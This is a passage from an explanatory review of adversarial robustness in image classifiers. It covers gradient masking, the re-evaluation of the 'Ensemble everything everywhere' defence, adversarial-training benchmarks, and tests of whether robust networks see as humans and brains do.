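| Worst result for each image, budget 8/255 | 7% | 49% |

Reporting only the first three rows would make the network with hidden gradients look much better. But a many-step attack should do at least as much damage as a one-step attack, and here it does less. An attack without gradients should not beat one that uses them. An attacker with no limit on changes to the picture can replace it entirely, so accuracy should fall to zero.

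Athalye and colleagues list these three warning signs and two more: random changes cause errors that gradient attacks miss, and a larger budget does not make attacks more successful. VOneNet passed at least one of these checks, because larger budgets eventually reduced its accuracy to zero.

Passing all five checks doesn't prove that a defence is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers have come to treat the checks as conclusive, although they don't cover every case of hidden gradients. Their warning concerns defences that add noise to a network, as several brain-inspired defences do.

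### A defence based on eye movements

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) suggested that human vision is robust partly because people classify what they see from a varied stream of images, never from a single still picture. The eyes constantly make tiny involuntary movements, and larger ones bring an object in and out of the sharp centre of vision, so the images reaching the brain are slightly shifted and vary in blur and colour.

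Their defence imitates it by making four copies of each CIFAR image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. It adds noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour at random. The network receives all four copies at once.

The defence also uses the network's earlier layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes the final layer label a dog as a car, most earlier layers still contain information indicating that the image shows a dog. They trained a simple classifier on each layer and combined the classifiers' predictions with a voting rule called CrossMax.

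Suppose two layers give "dog" and "car" scores of (3, 1) and (4, 2), while an attack has pushed a third layer's scores to (0, 20). The average scores are 2.3 for "dog" and 7.7 for "car", so "car" wins because of the one attacked layer. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score, which gives (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts the highest score for each category, which changes nothing here. Finally, it takes a middle-ranking score for each category, such as the median, instead of the average. The median is 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", so "dog" wins.

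On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, a network with the four copies alone kept 41% accuracy under a version of AutoAttack for models that use noise. Adding the votes of earlier layers raised this to 53%, and combining three such networks raised it to 72%. The full system reached 48% on CIFAR-100. The best adversarially trained models at the time scored 73.7% on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100, so the system seemed to perform about as well without adversarial training. With some adversarial training added, it reached 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100, which would have been records. However, the CIFAR-10 figures came from 128 images, which gives a standard error of about 4 points.

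Following the defended network's gradient from a blank image towards "cat" produced a picture with recognisable cat-like features, whereas doing this with an ordinary network usually produces something that looks like noise. The cat-like features suggested that the gradient was usable and that the network relied on the same features as people.

### The re-evaluation and Fort's reply

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, concluded that much of this robustness came from gradient masking. They found evidence of this with two existing tests. First, they plotted how the loss changed around an image and found a spiky surface that became much smoother when they held the noise fixed. Second, they rebuilt the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack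 found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to measure the defence.

They then measured accuracy under progressively stronger attacks, using 100 images from each dataset and a single network trained with the published code:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Also working around CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
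| Also averaging over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more computation and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Much of the drop came from working around CrossMax, so the voting rule had been hiding the gradient as well as outvoting fooled layers. The table also shows that AutoAttack alone is not enough to measure robustness. Its designers call it a minimal test, and a defence with an unusual component needs to be tested with an attack adapted to that component.

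An early version of the re-evaluation reported that the defence had almost no robustness. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack had exceeded the agreed budget. It ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round could add another 8/255 to the result of the last, so the total change could reach 160/255. The researchers who ran the re-evaluation acknowledged the mistake, and the table uses their corrected figures. They now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

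Fort also tested a stronger version of the defence that used all 54 layers of the network. He reported a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 at the proper budget. The models differed, so this result is compatible with the 13.8%, but it is still far below the original 48%.

Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the network, because they change what people see. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images, and most people agreed with the network in calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. This is weak evidence, since there were only two images and the audience chose from a short list of answers. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their attacks produced recognisable changes and others did not. Fort's objection could still matter for CIFAR images, which are so small and blurry that a change of 8/255 may sometimes change what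 people see in them.

The defence seems to add some robustness, because ordinary networks score about zero at this budget. But its biological inspiration and cat-like pictures were not good evidence of how much robustness it added. An earlier defence, ME-Net, also produced recognisable images but turned out to have little robustness.

### What ordinary defences achieve

Zhang and colleagues describe three approaches that have remained effective. Adversarial training is the most successful in practice. Certification calculates a minimum accuracy that is guaranteed under any attack within the budget, including future ones. Randomised smoothing trains a network on noisy images and combines its predictions on many noisy copies of an image, often a thousand or so, to give a guarantee that holds with high probability. VOneNet also uses noise but has no such guarantee. Despite their guarantees,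 certified and smoothed networks were still well behind adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10 at large budgets in 2020.

Researchers compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. Its records in August 2024 were 73.7% on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100. Older adversarially trained networks are also hard to beat. One from 2020 ranks only 30th, but its 28.9% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 is about twice that of the defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* after the re-evaluation.

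For larger photographs, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for four adversarially trained networks, checked on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 4/255.

| Network | Parameters | Unaltered images | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
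| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

Accuracy under AutoAttack is only 2 to 4 points lower than under PGD. The gap would probably be much larger if these networks relied on gradient masking. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L were also among the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench in February 2025, and three other models in that group built on their weights. Robust models do not necessarily classify images as people do, and Reznik and colleagues tested whether these do.

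The two largest networks in the table are also the most robust, although their training differed too. Mineault and colleagues cite a prediction that reaching human-level robustness on ImageNet through scale would take far more computing power than GPT-4 did. Researchers are also looking at computing power used when a model runs, rather than during training. ML Anthology's *Fort, Stanislav* lists a 2026 paper by Fort, Brian Bartoldson and others on trading this kind of computation for robustness.

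### Brain-inspired networks against this baseline

Few brain-inspired networks have been tested at the budgets that RobustBench uses. The table sets the available figures beside those for adversarial training.

| Network | Images | Largest change to any pixel | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four adversarially trained networks | ImageNet | 4/255 | 42–62% |
| VOneNet | ImageNet | 4/255 | Close to chance |
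| VOneNet | ImageNet | 1/255 | About 26% |
| CNNs trained on strong blur | ImageNet | 0.26/255 | About 20% |
| Best adversarially trained network, August 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 74% |
| *Ensemble everything everywhere* | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 11% |
| ResNet-18 trained on mouse V1 | Greyscale CIFAR-10 | 0.87/255 | About 50% |

Adversarial training gives much more robustness at equal attack budgets. At 4/255, VOneNet's accuracy falls nearly to chance, while the weakest of the four adversarially trained networks keeps 42%. Differences in the networks' size and design are unlikely to explain such a large gap. *Ensemble everything everywhere* falls short of adversarial training by a similar margin on CIFAR-10. The comparison is indirect for the network trained on mouse V1, but by Li and colleagues' figures, adversarial training gave robustness to changes more than eight times as large.

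VOneNet has also lost its original advantage in accuracy on unaltered photographs. In 2020 it was about 9 points more accurate on them than an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The newer adversarially trained networks reach 71% to 80%, roughly VOneNet's level or better, so adversarial training no longer sacrifices as much ordinary accuracy.

No fair comparison exists for most of the other methods. The fMRI study gives its main results as relative accuracy, and the EEG study mostly used much smaller budgets. Attias and colleagues tested their pixel-based target only with attacks that do not use the network's gradients, and the tests of AligNet included no attacks.

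Hoak and colleagues made the broadest comparison using AutoAttack, across 144 existing models. At a budget of 0.25/255, a model's average similarity to neural recordings explained 9% of the variation in accuracy under attack. Its average score on engineering tests, such as recognising corrupted images, explained 19%. At 1/255, neither explained more than 3%.

A fair test would train the same architecture on the same images in four ways: normally, with brain data, with adversarial training, and with both. It would report accuracy on unaltered images, under AutoAttack at 1/255 and 4/255, and under an attack adapted to any noise or unusual component in the model. The combination matters most to an engineer, who could use both methods. Combining them brought only a tiny gain in the simulation by Mineault and colleagues, but nobody has run the full comparison with real recordings on large photographs.

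## Testing whether a robust model sees as people do

Adversarial training gives networks the most robustness to attack, but a robust network may still see quite differently from people. It could still label a photograph of a lion correctly after an attacker slightly alters it, but also label another picture a lion when no person would.

### Evidence that robust networks are more human-like

People usually don't notice when an attacker alters a photograph to change an ordinary network's output. But altering an image to steer an adversarially trained network can also change what people see in it, as Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo showed in *Strong and precise modulation of human percepts via robustified ANNs* (2023).

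Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied "model metamers", images that produce nearly the same response in a network as a real photograph, even if their pixels are very different. If people also recognise the object in a metamer, the network ignores some of the same differences that people do. Reznik and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that robust networks share some of the sensitivities and invariances of biological vision.

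Recordings from monkeys also support this. Prince, Livingstone and Konkle (2025) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one as models of macaque IT cortex. Both predicted the neurons' responses to natural images about equally well, so the researchers also tested how well they could control the neurons with each model. In such a test, researchers use a model to design images that should raise or lower a neuron's firing, then show them to a monkey. According to Reznik and colleagues, a 2026 study by Prince and others found that adversarially trained models gave stronger control than ordinary ones.

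Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026) found similar evidence in hearing. They chose sounds for which robust and ordinary networks made different predictions, and the robust networks predicted activity in the human auditory cortex substantially better.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* shows why tests on ordinary photographs can miss such differences. An ordinary model of the brain's face area and a robust one might score the same on unaltered photographs. But an invisible change to an image can make the ordinary model predict a weak response instead of a strong one, while the robust model's prediction barely changes.

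But a change to a picture can influence both a network and people even if the network doesn't see as people do. Suppose people recognise lions by their manes, while a network uses both the mane and the yellow colour. Adding a mane to a picture makes both more likely to answer "lion". To find out that the network also relies on colour, researchers need a picture in which the mane and the colour suggest different answers.

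### Images that make two models disagree

Controversial stimuli are images designed to make two models confidently give different answers. Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute explains the idea with handwritten digits. If two models classify ordinary digits almost perfectly, their accuracy can't show which is more human-like. But if one classifies an image as a 3 and the other as a 7, at most one of them can match a person's answer.

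Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte tried this in 2020 with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. When a robust network disagreed with an ordinary one, people tended to agree with the robust network. When two robust networks disagreed, the images were often unrecognisable, so people's answers revealed little about where they place the boundaries between categories.

Reznik and colleagues solved this problem by searching only among pictures that an image generator called BigGAN can produce. The generator turns 128 numbers and a mixture of two categories, such as "lion" and "container ship", into a picture that contains something like an object. The search looks for a picture x with a low value of:

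L = −log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x)

Here p₁(A | x) is the probability the first network gives to category A, and p₂(B | x) is the probability the second network gives to category B. If both are 0.9, L is 0.21. If both networks favour A, with p₁(A | x) = 0.98 and p₂(B | x) = 0.01, L is 4.63. L is therefore low only when the first network is confident in A and the second is confident in B.

The search tries 22 pictures at a time and uses the best ones to choose the next 22, for up to 500 rounds. It needs only the networks' outputs, so gradient masking can't interfere with it.

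The researchers used the four adversarially trained networks whose accuracy under attack was reported earlier. These form six pairs, and there are 56 ways to assign the two networks in a pair different categories from a list of eight. The researchers kept three images for each combination, for a total of 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images.

Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, so every image received ten judgements. With no time limit, they chose between the two networks' answers for each image and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how well different predictors matched an individual's choices.

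| Predictor | Images | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| The four networks | Made to split that network from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| The four networks | Made to split two other networks | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks | All | 60.7–73.2% |
| Another person | All | 81.3% on average |
| Majority of the other nine people | All | 85.9% |

On images designed to make the four networks disagree, the networks predicted people's answers no better than guessing. The majority choice of other people predicted individual answers with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy, so the images were not just ambiguous. Even when all ten people agreed, the networks matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. The networks also matched people's answers about 50% of the time when people said they were certain.

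On a more sensitive score, which also compared how confident people and networks were, the two convolutional networks weakly resembled people, scoring 0.10 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. The two transformers' scores were not clearly different from zero.

### How to read the near-chance scores

The four networks' scores had to average about 50%, because each image splits two networks and every answer matches one and contradicts the other. But one network could still have scored much higher than the rest. When people's choices were simulated from one network's outputs, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the images targeting it. The experiment therefore shows that none of the four was clearly more human-like than the others, and that each failed to match people's answers about half the time when it disagreed with another network.

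People might have individual weaknesses that nobody knows how to target, so the 17 other networks, which the search did not target, give a fairer comparison with people. Even these networks agreed with people only 67.3% of the time on average, 14 percentage points less than people agreed with each other.

The 17 networks also agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time. On the distorted photographs in the Model-vs-Human tests, by contrast, networks mostly made the same mistakes. Many of the weaknesses that controversial images expose seem specific to one network. Feather and colleagues found something similar with metamers. People tended to recognise a network's metamers when other networks did.

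These results don't show how often robust networks and people disagree about ordinary pictures. Even if two networks disagreed about only one picture in a million, a good search could still find a thousand such pictures. Many of the images also blend two very different categories, such as a lion and a ship, and a camera would rarely capture such a blend. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep the same answer when a natural photograph changes slightly, but gives it little guidance about images like these.

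The study also cannot show whether adversarial training made the networks more or less human-like, because it tested no ordinary networks for comparison. Among the 17 other networks, greater robustness was not significantly related to agreement with people. With only 17 networks, a correlation would have to be around 0.5 to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

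Reznik and colleagues suggest that generative classifiers might do better. These learn what images of each category look like, whereas an ordinary classifier learns only how to tell the categories apart. In the 2020 study of digits and CIFAR-10, generative and partly generative classifiers predicted people's choices better than ordinary classifiers did. The approach remains untested on controversial images made from ImageNet categories.

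### Correlations across 144 models

Hoak and colleagues compared 144 models to ask more broadly whether models that resemble brains and people tend to be harder to attack. They used scores from 105 tests in Brain-Score, a public collection of neural, behavioural and engineering tests. For each group of tests, the table shows how much of the variation in accuracy under AutoAttack the average score explained.

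| Average score | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to neural recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Similarity to human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering tests | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

The percentages fall as the attack gets stronger, perhaps because ordinary networks such as ResNet-50 get almost nothing right at 1/255, which would leave little variation for any score to explain. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that resemblance matters less.

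Averaging test scores can also hide useful tests, because higher scores go with higher robustness on some tests and lower robustness on others. At the largest budget, similarity to V2 neurons' responses to natural textures predicted robustness best among the neural tests. Among the engineering tests, a preference for shape over texture was the best predictor. Tests based on fMRI tended to have the most negative correlations with robustness.

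Even the best individual tests were limited predictors of robustness. Their correlations with it appear to reach only about 0.4, which would explain 16% of the variation in the models' ranking. Hoak and colleagues calculated 315 correlations (105 tests at three budgets), so about 16 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no test were related to robustness. Researchers would need to confirm the best tests on new models before training a network to do well on them.

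The robust models had similar profiles across the tests, while the vulnerable ones varied widely. Hoak and colleagues conclude that resembling people in particular ways leads to robustness. Adversarial training may instead produce both the robustness and the profile, since some of the models had undergone it. Training networks to improve on one test at a time would help separate these explanations.

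### Predicting the network from the brain

The weak correlations could also mean that the scores are poor measures of similarity to the brain. Many scores test only how well a network predicts neural activity, so they miss the extra features that Muzellec and Kar's reverse test exposes.

Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, call a network's units "common" if IT activity can predict them and "unique" if it cannot. A network's adversarial robustness, training objective and number of feature dimensions all affected how well the neurons predicted it. According to *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), the link that Kar reported between brain-like units and human behaviour also holds for macaques. SciTechDaily reports that the researchers have released a toolkit for developers to run the test on their own models.

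Developers can also train a network to score better. *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) controlled the exponent α discussed earlier, which describes how quickly a network's variance falls from one dimension to the next. This raised a combined score for both directions to 55% above its starting value and made the network only modestly worse at predicting neurons.

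A network's combined score can rise without the network learning anything new from the brain. In the earlier example, the brain represents features A and B, while the network also represents C and D. If training removes C and D, the brain can predict everything in the network, although the network still represents A and B as before. The networks in the 2026 study used fewer effective dimensions after training, so this may explain some of the gain. Removing features could still make a network more robust if those features were fragile, but showing this would require testing the network under attack.

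### Matching the pattern across brain areas

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a brain-like model's internal activity should differ from a person's brain activity no more than another person's does. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) applied this standard to 47 vision models, using fMRI recordings of ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second videos.

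When the researchers used regression, the best models matched or beat the brain-to-brain score in almost every area. A model can predict a person's brain activity better than another person's recordings can, partly because fMRI recordings are noisy and a model's responses are not. When the researchers averaged the recordings of nine people to predict the tenth, the brain-to-brain score rose substantially.

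They then added a stricter test based on how each area relates to the others. One person's V1 activity resembles another person's V1 activity most, but it also resembles their V2 activity to some extent, and activity in more distant areas less. A model of V1 should reproduce this whole pattern. The invented scores below show how two models can match V1 equally well and still differ:

| Compared with | V1 | V2 | V4 | MST (a motion area) |
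|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Model A's pattern correlates with the human one at 0.99, and model B's at −0.23. Model B may still be useful for predicting V1 activity, but it probably predicts it using features that V1 lacks.

The patterns were very consistent from person to person, and no model matched them as well as another person's brain did. The V-JEPA 2 models, which learn from video and had the highest ordinary scores overall, matched the patterns poorly in most brain areas. The study lists no adversarially trained models, so it doesn't show whether robust models would do better.

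### When fitting favours the wrong model

Regression also makes it hard to tell which model is most brain-like, because very different models can predict brain responses similarly well after fitting. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine network architectures with fMRI responses to 62 object images. After training and fitting, all nine predicted the responses well.

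In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan tested whether the best-fitting model is the right one. They used the odd-one-out choices from THINGS and a case where they knew the correct answer:

- They fitted a linear transformation to each of 20 networks so that it predicted people's choices as well as possible. For a network with 1,000 units, this transformation has a million adjustable weights.
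- They used one of the fitted networks to generate artificial choices, with as much randomness as real people's choices have.
- They fitted all 20 original networks to the artificial choices and checked which one best predicted choices about new images.

The network that had generated the choices should have won, but with a few thousand choices it won less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. It won less than half the time with 100,000 choices and less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. A version of CLIP often won when another network had generated the choices.

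Giving the networks less freedom to fit the data made the right one easier to identify, but also made their predictions worse. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) argues that comparisons between models and brains can avoid this trade-off. It bases the fitting on the transformations needed to map one animal's responses onto another's, and reports that the comparison can then be strict without the models predicting poorly.

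Avitan and Golan's figures apply to human choices, and they caution that the problem could be more or less severe with brain recordings. Real studies also have a difficulty that the simulation avoided, because none of the candidate models is a brain.

One suggested remedy is to test models on images that make them disagree. An adversarially trained network and an ordinary version of it would be a useful pair to test, because people's answers on those images would show which is closer to human vision. Researchers could do the same with a network trained on brain recordings and a control trained on shuffled recordings.
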